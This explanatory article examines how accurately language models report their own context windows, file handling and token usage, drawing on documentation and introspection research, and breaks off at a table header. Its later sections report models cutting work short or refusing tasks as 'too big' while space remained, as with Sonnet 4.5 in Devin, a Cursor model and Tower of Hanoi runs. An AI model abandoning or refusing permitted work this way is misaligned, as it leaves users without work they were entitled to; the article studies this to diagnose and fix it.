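# How reliably language models report their own input handling and limits

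## What a language model receives, and where its statements about itself come from

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts how it continues. A chatbot is a language model set up to hold a conversation. People often ask chatbots about themselves, such as how much they can read, when their training ended, or whether they looked at a whole file. A *self-report* is any statement a model makes about itself, whether about its input, limits, settings, abilities or inner workings. Many self-reports are correct, but others are out of date, true of a different product, or made up, and readers can't tell which from the wording.

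Suppose a user uploads a 120-page report as a PDF and, before requesting a summary, asks the chatbot how long a document it can take and whether it reads the footnotes. An engineer at the company could look up both answers. Whether the model can give them depends on what it receives.

### From the file to the model

Software called the *ingestion layer* turns an uploaded file or a web page into text or images, and the model receives those instead of the original. According to *PDF support*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, the software makes an image of each PDF page, extracts the page's text, and supplies the two together. According to *File inputs*, the corresponding guide from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the model also receives a PDF as text and page images, but it receives a Word document as text alone, without the charts and pictures. For a spreadsheet, it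 receives at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, along with a machine-written summary.

What a model receives from a file depends on the product as much as on the format. In the Claude app, Anthropic analyses both text and visuals in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text in longer ones. The user's 120-page report therefore loses its charts there, but would keep them if a 20-page annex were removed. If a developer sends all 120 pages through the API, the interface other programs use to call the model, a Claude model with a large enough context window receives images of every page. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, passes on at most eight images when its text-recognition engine handles a PDF. So "do you read the charts?" has no single answer for a given model. The same is true of footnotes, whose conversion has its own complications.

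The model receives only what the software passes on. Unless the software adds a note about what it left out, a page whose chart was dropped looks to the model much like a page that never had one, apart from clues such as a caption with nothing above it.

The text then becomes *tokens*, the units a model reads and writes, each usually a word or part of a word. The model works on numbers that stand for these tokens, not on letters. Anthropic estimates that a PDF page typically contains 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text, so the user's report would come to 180,000 to 360,000 tokens before any images. When several files uploaded together to ChatGPT Enterprise exceed 110,000 tokens, OpenAI divides that allowance among the documents and sends the remaining text only to a search index, from which the system can fetch passages later.

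The *system prompt* is text that the developer or operator places before the user's messages. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps use one to supply the current date at the start of every conversation. That prompt does not apply to the API, so the same model can start with different information about itself depending on how the user reached it.

The system prompt, the conversation and the converted report must all fit in the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens a model can work with at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts everything in the request toward this limit, including images and the definitions of any tools the model may use. The model's output also counts, including any reasoning it writes before the answer. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the window to working memory and contrasts it with the much larger body of text used to train the model. The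 software resends earlier messages with each new one, and in a long chat it may drop the oldest to make room.

A model has little chance to notice when it reaches its length limit. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's API rejects the request with an error, and the model never runs. If the answer reaches the limit before it is complete, generation stops and the software records the reason for the developer. The token count also goes to the developer, in a usage field attached to each response. Only two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, receive a running count of the space left.

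To produce output, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model generates a statement about itself, such as "Yes, I read footnotes", the same way it generates a sentence about the French Revolution, without looking up a specification.

### Four sources of a self-report

A language model's statements about itself could come from four sources: the text it learned from, later training that teaches it an identity, the text now in its context, and its own internal states.

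*Training text* is the largest source of a model's statements about itself, and the least suitable. People wrote most of it before the model existed, so its information about language models concerns earlier ones. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced an increase from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens, about 75,000 words. A later model trained on many such pages may well give 100,000 a high probability as the answer to the user's first question, although Anthropic's largest windows now hold ten times as much. A model can learn from training text how language models work in general and what limits were usual at the time, but not what its developer decided after collecting the data or how a later app will convert a PDF.

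*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on whether models can observe their own states, points out that a model in training mostly predicts what other authors wrote. The word "I" in a forum post refers to the person posting, so examining its own workings would hardly help the model predict that person's next word. Ordinary text prediction therefore rewards a model for learning about people far more than for learning about itself.

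Developers correct some of this with *identity training*. Ai2, a non-profit research institute that releases its training data openly, published the set of 24 short exchanges it made for its OLMo 2 models. They pair questions such as "Who built you?" and "Are you ChatGPT?" with fixed answers. One asks for the model's favourite drink, and the scripted reply denies having preferences and then admits to a weakness for kombucha. A model trained on these examples can repeat that answer as fluently as it names its maker. No exchange in the set mentions context length or footnotes. If Ai2 had added one about context length, the model might give the right figure until that figure changed. Identity training can supply any stable fact that a developer thinks to write down, but not facts that vary between apps or uploads.

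*Text in the context* can supply facts about the model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of the company's models, gives the model's name and lists its current siblings. It also describes a suspension of two other Claude models in June 2026 and says that the model knows of these events only from the notice itself. A model's written reasoning sometimes shows it using this source. In a transcript in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a later Ai2 model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Think, responds to a message containing only the digit 1. In its reasoning, the model took its name and a cutoff date of December 2024 from the system prompt, though nobody had asked for either.

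The Opus 5 prompt is less help with the user's first question. Its product information contains no window size, and the prompt instructs the model to answer product questions, including those about message limits, by saying that it does not know and pointing to the support site. But the published prompt may not be everything the model gets. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described the tool's rules in detail and said they came from further blocks of text after the core prompt. Willison concluded that important parts of the prompt remain unpublished. The model's account of the source is itself a self-report, and the model could have learned the rules in training, but text in the context is more likely to explain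 such a specific description.

The converted report is also in the context, so the model can partly answer the second question. If the text of footnote 14 arrived, the model can quote it, and a quotation that matches the original is better evidence than a general assurance. The model has no access to footnotes that didn't arrive. Text in the context can also be false of the model reading it. Anthropic's prompt warns that users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages may contain a different model's self-reports.

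*Internal states* are the last source. While a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and some of the information in them appears nowhere in the text. Many current models, for instance, route each token through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) uses the example of which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". This has an exact answer, which a guess would get right one time in 256 in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model computes the ranking, but training never shows the model its own routing. Geiping argues that the model therefore cannot report the routing accurately unless somebody trains it to, and goes on to train it to do so.

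Even a model with perfect access to its activations would have trouble answering the user, because the rule that drops charts from PDFs of more than 100 pages is in the app's software. The rule affects the activations only by changing the text and images the model receives.

### Accuracy, grounding and privileged access

Three separate tests apply to self-reports. The simplest is *accuracy*, or whether the statement matches the fact. A report is *grounded* if a change in the fact would change the report. A model has *privileged access* to something about itself if it can report it better than an outsider with the same evidence.

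Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives an example of a self-description that is accurate but not grounded. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, because its developer trained it to say so, not because it inspected its own architecture. If the developer had trained a different kind of network on the same examples, that network would presumably have described itself the same way. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) raises the general concern that a model's claim about itself can be true without arising *because* it is true, for instance when the model has learned the claim independently of the behaviour it describes.

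People who rely on an accurate but ungrounded report can't tell from the report when it has gone out of date. If a model learned in training that its app ignores charts in long PDFs, it will say so just as readily after the company changes the app to include them.

Reports that draw on the context fall in between. If someone changes the name in the system prompt, the model will usually give the new name, but if someone replaces the model without updating the prompt, the replacement will tend to give the old name. Such reports are based on the text, so their accuracy depends on whoever maintains the text keeping it correct.

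Privileged access is a stricter requirement. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, compare it to hunger, which you know you feel without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a measurement. They grant a model strict privileged access to a quantity only if the model can reliably recover it, because its internal states encode it, and an observer who has the model's input and output texts cannot. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require the model's way of getting the information to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example of a failure, a patient wakes up, reads a thermometer that somebody else used during the night, and correctly reports a fever. The report would have changed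 with the temperature, but anyone in the room could have made it.

A model that reads its window size from a system prompt is in the patient's position, which is good enough for the user with the 120-page report. Privileged access matters when the question is about something no document records, such as how sure the model was of an answer or what made it choose one option over another.

Lindsey sets four conditions for a model to show what the paper calls introspective awareness. Two of them are accuracy and grounding, in the same sense as above. *Internality* requires that the state influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. A model fails this condition if it notices its own odd replies earlier in a conversation and infers from them that a user has manipulated it, though the inference may be useful. *Metacognitive representation* requires that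 the model register that it is in the state before putting the state into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The question prompts the model to begin "I am thinking about", and the stimulation leads it to add "love". The sentence is true, but the model may not have represented the fact that it was thinking about love. Lindsey did not demonstrate this condition directly, but looked for indirect evidence by asking questions that the stimulated word alone could not answer.

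Researchers disagree about whether any current model meets all the criteria. Lindsey found limited and unreliable awareness in experiments with planted concepts. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) consider the evidence insufficient. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on privileged access as mixed.

### How to score a self-report

Scoring a model's report requires knowing the true value. The provider's documentation lists the size of the context window, provided the page covers the right model and product. The usage log records the number of tokens in a request. Where neither source exists, the tester has to create a known value by changing a setting or a file and recording the change.

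Asking a model once who made it is not enough, because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness and because the phrasing of the question can affect the answer. *STEMMA* (2026), a framework for testing whether models give a consistent identity, uses widely varied prompts. In one, a user has forgotten which model they are talking to and needs the right website to sort out a subscription. Another imagines a museum exhibit about the model 50 years from now. A third has letters missing from the key words, and a fourth uses the notation of formal logic, in which *y* is a company, *x* is "you", and *y* built *x*.

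To test whether an answer is grounded, a tester has to vary the fact and keep the question fixed. In the running example, the tester uploads the 120-page report to the Claude app and asks whether the model can see the charts, then repeats this in a fresh conversation with the report cut to 100 pages. A grounded answer should change from no to yes. An answer that stays the same will be right in one of the two cases, and a tester who tried only that case would score it as a success.

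In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured the behaviour of models from six labs in nine evaluations. One evaluation recorded, for each subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation *r* between the predicted and measured rates. An *r* of 1 means the predictions follow the measured rates exactly along a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The correlation was +0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation and +0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

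The models' descriptions of themselves were mostly a theory of AI assistants in general, although +0.24 looks like modest self-knowledge on its own. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" scored slightly higher, at +0.28, and the average of what *other* models predicted about themselves scored +0.35. In a further comparison, an outside model with access to the target's past results scored +0.28, while the target scored +0.19 with the same record. Asking about "you" did consistently lower the predicted rates of harmful behaviour, by 0.15 compared with asking about a generic agent.

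A low score can also mean that a model behaves much like other models, so it has nothing particular to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to a model. They calculated this share as 1 − (*r*<sub>pool</sub>/*c*)², where *r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and *c* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. The share was about 0.04 for which subjects a model finds hard, since models mostly struggle with the same ones, and as high as 0.97 in tests of whether a model follows company policy while carrying out a task. A model's failure to predict itself is stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge in the policy tests, but even there the models saw only the start of a long interaction, and the rest may be hard to forecast.

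A tester can make this comparison for the uploaded report in a few minutes by giving another company's model the same system prompt and converted pages, then asking it what inputs the chatbot accepts and whether the pages include the report's footnotes. If that model answers as accurately as the chatbot, the chatbot's answers are no evidence of privileged access, and the provider's documentation is the place to check them.

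## The size of the context window and how full it is

Whether a user's 120-page report will fit depends on the size of the context window and the number of tokens already in it. Companies publish window sizes, but the same model can have different window sizes in different products. The number of tokens in use usually grows with every message, and the software that counts them seldom passes the count to the model. A chatbot might therefore correctly give its window as a million tokens, but claim to be nearly out of space after using a tenth of it.

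### Documented window sizes

Training affects how long a text a model can handle well, but the operator of each product decides how much of that length to offer. Long inputs cost more to process, which gives operators a reason to offer less. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's developer page for one of its strongest models, input costs twice as much once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The model's context window in the API is 1,050,000 tokens, but even a developer can send at most 922,000 tokens of input, which leaves 128,000 for the output.

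ChatGPT's windows are much smaller. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan* (2026), a software vendor's summary of OpenAI's plan table, gives 27,000 tokens for the quick-answering "instant" models on the Free plan. According to OpenAI's *Pricing*, a window of that size holds about 12 pages of user input, because system instructions, stored memories and the model's own processing take up the rest. Google says the window in its Gemini app depends on the subscription. Through the API, its main Gemini 3 models accept up to 1,048,576 tokens of input. In a separate guide, AI Toolbox (2026) gives the same number for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, but for input and output combined.

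| Where the model runs | Context window (tokens) | Date | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Claude API: Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude API: Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 200,000 | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI API: GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | October 2026 | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, instant models: Free | 27,000 | September 2026 | AI Toolbox |
| ChatGPT, instant models: Go, Plus, Business | 54,000 | September 2026 | AI Toolbox |
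| ChatGPT, instant models: Pro, Enterprise | 128,000 | September 2026 | AI Toolbox |
| ChatGPT, reasoning models: Go, Plus, Business, Enterprise | 256,000 | September 2026 | AI Toolbox |
| ChatGPT, reasoning models: Pro | 400,000 | September 2026 | AI Toolbox |
| Gemini API: Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | October 2026 | AI Toolbox |
| Gemini app: no subscription | 32,000 | April 2026 | Google |
| Gemini app: AI Plus | 128,000 | April 2026 | Google |
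| Gemini app: AI Pro, AI Ultra | 1,000,000 | April 2026 | Google |

The user's report is at least 180,000 tokens long, which is too long for several of these windows. ChatGPT's reasoning models have a 256,000-token window, but in June 2026 OpenAI divided it into 128,000 tokens for input and 128,000 for output, so the report would not fit. Claude Haiku 4.5 might have room for the text, but Anthropic accepts at most 100 images or PDF pages per request to a model with a 200,000-token window, compared with 600 for its million-token models. A successful upload doesn't prove that the text fits, because a product may accept a file that exceeds its window. ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, sends the excess to a search index.

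### Why a model may not know its own window

GPT-6 Astra has a *knowledge cutoff* of April 30, 2026, meaning that its training data contains little or nothing from after that date. That data almost certainly predates the page that gives the size of its context window. OpenAI could have taught it the size in later training, but no single figure would be right in both ChatGPT and the API.

Operators can also change the limit without changing the model. In 2025, Willison noted that Anthropic had raised the context window of Claude Sonnet 4, a model already in use, from 200,000 tokens to a million. If the model had learned the original figure, it would have kept reporting it after the change.

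A model may learn incorrect as well as outdated information about its predecessors. *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (2024), which is typical of the text that might end up in training data, lists Claude 3 with a window of a million tokens, a length that Anthropic had offered only to selected customers. Its appendix also describes a model as forgetting the entire session once it exceeds the limit, which doesn't match the behaviour Anthropic documents. A model trained on that appendix could repeat both statements.

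Current documentation is a better source, though a company's own pages sometimes conflict. In June 2026, one OpenAI help page listed a 16,000-token window for Free users of GPT-5.5 Instant, while the pricing page listed 27,000. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, the help page listed at least 256,000 tokens for all paid plans, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* listed 196,000 for Enterprise customers. OpenAI may have updated some pages before others. By December the help page, retitled *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, no longer included window sizes.

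The limit that the software enforces can also differ from the documented one. In *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports that the documentation for a robotics model gave an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens, but the API rejected anything over 131,072. The API also returned the lower figure when the developer's program requested the model's specifications. The developer wondered whether the mismatch was a bug. A model with a tool for requesting its own specifications could report the enforced limit without having learned it in training.

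Programs built on the API may lower the limit again. A *harness* is the program around a model that sends its input, runs its tools and manages its context. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness with a default limit of 272,000 tokens, although OpenAI's API accepts 1,050,000 for that model family. An answer of 1,050,000 tokens from the model would have been correct for the API but would have overstated the space available in the harness almost fourfold. In another experiment, they limited GPT-5.4 to 32,768 tokens, with 2,048 reserved for its response.

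Testers can use these differences to check whether a model's stated window size is based on its actual limit. OpenAI's June help page listed a window of 16,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 Instant, depending on the plan. A tester with an account at each size could have asked the model for its window size several times on each account. If the model had always given the same figure, it would have been wrong on at least two of the plans. If its answers had matched the limit on each plan, it would most likely have found the limit in its system prompt or other supplied text.

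### Estimating how much is in use

Most models receive no token count, so a user who asks how full the context window is usually gets an estimate. A transformer has some information about each token's position, so its activations may well contain a rough signal of length. But ordinary text rarely includes a count of the tokens before it, so models get little training in converting that signal into a number.

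The model can instead work from the visible text, for instance by estimating the number of words and converting that to tokens, but even counting words is difficult. *TASE* (2025), a benchmark of how well models handle tokens and text length, found that counting accuracy fell sharply as sentences grew. One model could handle lengths of up to 250 words, but the user's report is hundreds of times longer.

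The conversion adds its own error. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens correspond to about 60 to 80 English words, or 0.6 to 0.8 words per token. Suppose the report is densely printed and has 150,000 words, or 1,250 per page. Dividing the words by the ratio gives the number of tokens:

- at 0.8 words per token, 187,500 tokens;
- at 0.75 words per token, 200,000 tokens;
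- at 0.6 words per token, 250,000 tokens.

The text would fit in a 200,000-token window with 12,500 tokens left at the highest ratio, but would exceed the window by 50,000 tokens at the lowest. Both ratios are within Google's range for ordinary English.

If the word count is right, the estimated number of tokens equals the true number multiplied by *r*<sub>true</sub>/*r*<sub>assumed</sub>, where *r* is the number of words per token. For the 150,000-word report, a model that assumes 0.8 when the true ratio is 0.6 will estimate 187,500 tokens instead of 250,000, which is 25% too low. A model that assumes 0.6 when the true ratio is 0.8 will give an estimate one third too high. Counting each word as one token gives 150,000 tokens, which is 20% below the true count if the ratio is 0.8 and 40% below if it is 0.6.

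Estimating from pages is even riskier. Google describes a million-token window as enough for up to 1,500 pages, or about 667 tokens per page. That gives 80,000 tokens for the report, less than half the low end of Anthropic's estimate. Google is probably assuming a less crowded page, since its figure corresponds to 500 words per page at 0.75 words per token. A model that had learned Google's rule could tell the user that the report would fit comfortably in a 128,000-token window, even though a dense PDF of that length would exceed it.

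A text's token count also depends on its language and on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Different models use different tokenizers. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) warns that translating a text can drastically change its token count.

An estimate based on words also leaves out page images and tool definitions. Anthropic's API keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context by default for newer models but removes it for older ones such as Haiku 4.5, so the same conversation can take up different amounts of space in two models.

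Shao and colleagues gave three models the same 50 prompts of varying length, asked each model to estimate the number of tokens in its current context, and compared the answers with the lengths the providers reported. For longer prompts, the models repeatedly gave the same few values, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400 tokens. GPT-5.4 came closest to the true counts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess low.

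A model that gives the same precise-looking figure, such as 9,800, for prompts of clearly different lengths is not tracking the length. Shao and colleagues conjecture that the recurring values come from token counts in the models' training data. If so, the models were repeating plausible numbers, much as a model might repeat an old window size. The test was small, and both companies have since released models that may do better.

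An observer could often make the same estimate from the same text. One prompt in *Lost in Context* (2026), for example, gives the model a complete solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and asks how many tokens the solution took to generate. Another model could attempt this from the printed solution, so a good answer would not by itself show privileged access.

### Giving the model a count

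In a second part of their test, Shao and colleagues inserted a token count 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the prompt. The models' estimates improved, and they improved more when the count came later. This is consistent with a model starting from that count and estimating only the length of the text after it.

A model that reads a correct token count partway through its context can estimate the total more accurately without being any better at judging length. Suppose a context contains 200,000 tokens and the model always judges lengths to be 25% shorter than they are. Without a count, it would estimate 150,000 tokens, an error of 50,000. If it reads a count of 50,000 a quarter of the way through, it needs to estimate only the remaining 150,000 tokens, which it would judge to be 112,500, for a total of 162,500. If it reads a count of 150,000 three quarters of the way through, its total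 would be 187,500, an error of 12,500.

Shao and colleagues also supplied counts in their main experiments. Several of their agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) received a readout of the tokens in use and the limit. One was instructed to compress its context when the readout passed 22,000 out of 32,768. Another could delete material from its own context by editing a file, and could use the readout to check whether this had worked. It was told that if the count had not dropped after it moved a batch of data to disk, the batch was still in its context.

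Anthropic built a similar count into its API. In September 2025, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "built-in context awareness". Anthropic's documentation describes this awareness as text that the API adds to the model's input. The system prompt of every request contains the total budget, 200,000 tokens. Each time the model calls a tool, such as a search program, the API adds an update. One example lists 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. The budget includes image tokens, which a model could hardly estimate by counting words.

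A model that reports 165,000 tokens remaining has read that number in its input. In a conversation without tool calls, the model receives the total size of the context window but no updates on how much remains, so it still has to estimate how much space a report the user provides takes up.

Only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive these notices, and Anthropic has since deprecated Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, a step before retirement. Developers can give some models a *task budget*, an explicit token allowance, through a beta feature. The developer chooses this allowance, so a model could report its task budget correctly and still be wrong about its context window.

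A model with accurate figures for its context window may still use them poorly. For example, it may show *context anxiety*, cutting its work short as if space were running out when enough remains.

### What happens at the limit

When Anthropic's API rejects a request as too long, the request never reaches the model. Information about the rejection could reach the model only if the user or the harness included it in a later, shorter request.

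The context window can also fill up partway through an answer. Suppose a developer sends 180,000 tokens to a model with a 200,000-token window and allows up to 64,000 tokens of output. For Claude models older than the 4.5 generation, the API rejects this request by default because the total of 244,000 tokens exceeds the window. For newer models, it accepts the request, and the answer stops after 20,000 tokens if it hasn't already finished.

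The model does no processing after the cut. If it later receives the conversation, it may see that its previous answer ends mid-sentence and infer that something interrupted it, but it can't tell from the broken sentence whether the cause was the window, a lower limit on output or a user who pressed stop. In this example the input and the answer already fill the window, so another message won't fit unless the software removes something first.

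Chat apps can make room in the context window by dropping the oldest messages, which Anthropic calls "first in, first out". The model then receives a conversation that begins partway through. It might detect the gap from a reply to a missing question or a reference to a missing table. If the software removed complete exchanges and later messages don't mention them, the remaining text may contain no sign of the loss.

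Another method is *compaction*, which frees space by replacing earlier parts of the context with a summary, so a conversation can continue past the length of the window. Anthropic offers it in beta for Claude 4.6 and later models. The model may recognise the summary as a summary, but it can't recover a detail that the summary left out unless the harness saved the original elsewhere. Compaction also lowers the number of tokens in use, so a long conversation can have a nearly empty window.

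*LLMs in Qualitative Research* warns that researchers who use chat interfaces may not realize they have exceeded the context window. Google tells Gemini users that when content exceeds the window, answers may not take all of it into account or may miss connections between its parts.

The same symptoms can appear before the window is full, because accuracy and recall also fall as a context grows, an effect called *context rot*. This makes complaints about forgetful chatbots hard to interpret. Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* covers one user's claim that Gemini could take in a huge file at first, but its working memory in the chat then fell to about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages. Google advertised up to a million tokens for the relevant plans and had not yet answered the outlet's questions. The app may have been dropping messages, or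 the model may have used the remaining text poorly.

Asking Gemini which explanation is right would help little if it receives no record of deleted messages. A user can learn more by asking for the exact wording of an early message that nobody has repeated since. If the model quotes a long and unusual sentence correctly, the sentence is almost certainly still available to it, whether in the conversation, in a summary or through a search tool. A wrong quotation doesn't show that the message is gone, because the model might have misquoted a message still in its context.

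## Acting on a wrong estimate of the space left

Suppose the user asks the chatbot to summarize the 120-page report page by page, and it stops at page 70 with a message that the rest won't fit. A developer can check the usage log to see whether there was room for the other 50 pages. If there was, the model showed context anxiety, a term that describes a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about feelings.

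Let *L* be the limit, *U* the tokens already used and *N* the tokens that the rest of the task needs. The model has room to finish if

*U* + *N* ≤ *L*

A model that stops too soon may be underestimating *L*, or overestimating *U* or *N*. It may also have made no estimate, if its training rewarded short work. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a token count in the prompt can correct its estimates of *U* and *L*, but not of *N*.

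### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in long coding sessions

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5, running in the company's coding agent Devin, took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. It also wrote more notes to itself as it neared the end of the window, and it sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

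An instruction at the start of the prompt did not stop the rushing, so Cognition's engineers added reminders at the end as well. They also switched on the model's million-token window, then in beta, but let Devin use only 200,000 tokens of it. This worked better than they expected, and the model then behaved normally.

The trick comes close to a test of grounding, because it changed the window the model appeared to have without changing the usable space. After 150,000 tokens, Devin could use 50,000 more in either setup, but a model working with a limit of a million would calculate that 850,000 remained. The rushing therefore seems to have depended on the model's figure for *L*, not on Devin's real limit. Sonnet 4.5 probably took that figure from the API's budget notices. Those notices also include a running count, which makes the model's low estimates harder to understand. Cognition doesn't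 explain the discrepancy or report how large the errors were or how often the model rushed.

*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes similar behaviour in the code editor Cursor. As its context window filled, an unnamed model began refusing work, saying the task seemed too big. The developers reduced the refusals by adjusting the prompt.

Anthropic saw this problem in its own harness for long coding jobs. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early even after compaction, which lowers *U* but has the same agent continue from a summary. Anthropic's engineers turned to *context resets*, in which the harness clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a handoff document listing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets take extra time and tokens, and the new agent depends on the document being complete. The early wrap-ups largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5,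 and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

Some early stopping may be a reasonable response to missing information. A model has no way to detect that its harness will compact the conversation at the limit unless its input mentions this. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to tell Claude about automatic compaction, because otherwise it may try to finish as the limit approaches. Without that notice, a model could estimate *L* and *U* exactly and still wrongly conclude that the work must end at the limit.

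### Six models and the Tower of Hanoi

These accounts come from engineers fixing products, who had little reason to count cases. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi to measure the behaviour. The player moves a stack of *n* disks one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so a tester can calculate how long a full answer should be. The researchers asked each of six models to write out every move for 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes, from 2 disks to 12. API errors left 1,585 usable runs out of 1,620.

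Language models acting as judges searched the reasoning for remarks that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. The researchers classed a failure as anxiety-driven if the tested model made such a remark and abandoned the puzzle, and as a capability failure if it attempted the puzzle and got the moves wrong.

| Model | Anxiety-driven share of failures | Average accuracy | Output limit (tokens) | Estimated tokens for a 12-disk answer |
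|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% | 64,000 | 102,375 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 64% | 60,000 | 53,235 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% | 60,000 | 53,235 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 74% | 128,000 | 53,235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% | 64,000 | 102,375 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% | 65,536 | 53,235 |

Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had trouble with, rarely gave up on the puzzle. This doesn't contradict Cognition's finding, because writing out one long answer is a different task from hours of coding with tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up least often but also had the lowest accuracy, because it usually tried the puzzle and got the moves wrong.

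On a sample of 50 pieces of reasoning, the judges flagged 21.2% of those that human annotators considered free of anxiety, and missed 20% of those that the annotators flagged. The annotators also often disagreed with each other (κ = 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The judges' errors probably can't explain the gap between 73.4% and 5.1%, but they may explain the gap between 10.7% and 5.1%.

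Some of the remarks that the judges counted were probably true. A 12-disk puzzle takes 2<sup>12</sup> − 1 = 4,095 moves. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that each line of the answer, such as "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C", takes about 13 tokens in most of the models and about 25 in the Claude models, which use a different tokenizer. The full answer would then need:

- at 13 tokens per move, 4,095 × 13 = 53,235 tokens;
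- at 25 tokens per move, 4,095 × 25 = 102,375 tokens.

The Claude models could write at most 64,000 tokens. By this estimate, the 12-disk answer would not fit, so a Claude model that declined to write it out for lack of space was right, although the researchers state that every puzzle fitted within the limits. The estimate may be too high, because Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk puzzles, and a full answer would fit only at 15.6 tokens per move or fewer. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had room for the answer, but only 6,765 tokens left for any reasoning that counted toward the limit.

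The 10-disk puzzles are a fairer test. A full answer needs 1,023 moves, or at most 25,575 tokens, so it would fit unless a model had already used more than half its limit on reasoning. The researchers also tested models on finding the shortest path across a grid, where they estimated that even the largest answer needed only about 7,000 tokens. Runs that contained remarks about length were again less accurate.

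### Whether wrong estimates make models give up

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a puzzle will take, which amounts to too high a figure for *N*. As evidence, they calculated the ratio

*T* = estimated tokens / actual tokens

The models' estimates were about 24% too high in runs with signs of context anxiety and 19% too low in the other runs. A regression that adjusted for the model and the number of disks linked anxiety to a drop in accuracy of 15.3 percentage points. Correct answers with signs of anxiety also used 54% more tokens. Since the number of disks fixes the length of the shortest solution, most of the extra tokens were probably reasoning.

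But each model made its estimate only after it had answered, by counting the tokens in its finished solution, excluding the reasoning. The result measures how well a model counts the tokens in existing text, not how long it expected the answer to be when it decided whether to go on. If a model gave up after 200 tokens and then put the length at 248, its estimate would be 24% too high, but that error would not show how long the model had expected the full answer to be.

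Giving up could even produce the pattern by itself. Shao and colleagues found that models tend to repeat a few values when they estimate token counts. A model that guessed 1,000 tokens for every text would guess too high for short texts and too low for long ones. If the abandoned puzzles ended in short answers, the estimates for them would be too high *because* the model had stopped.

The link with accuracy is also only a correlation. The regression compares runs by the same model on puzzles of the same size, but a model that loses track of the disks halfway through a run may become more likely both to remark on the length and to fail. It would be better to ask the model for its estimate before it starts, or to give it the same puzzle with different stated limits and record where it gives up.

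The fine-tuning experiment comes closer to a causal test. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on reasoning that had led to correct solutions and contained no remarks about length. They trained an otherwise identical control model on correct reasoning with the remarks left in. The training examples used only even numbers of disks, and the researchers then tested both models on odd numbers.

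| Disks | Anxiety rate before | Anxiety rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy of control |
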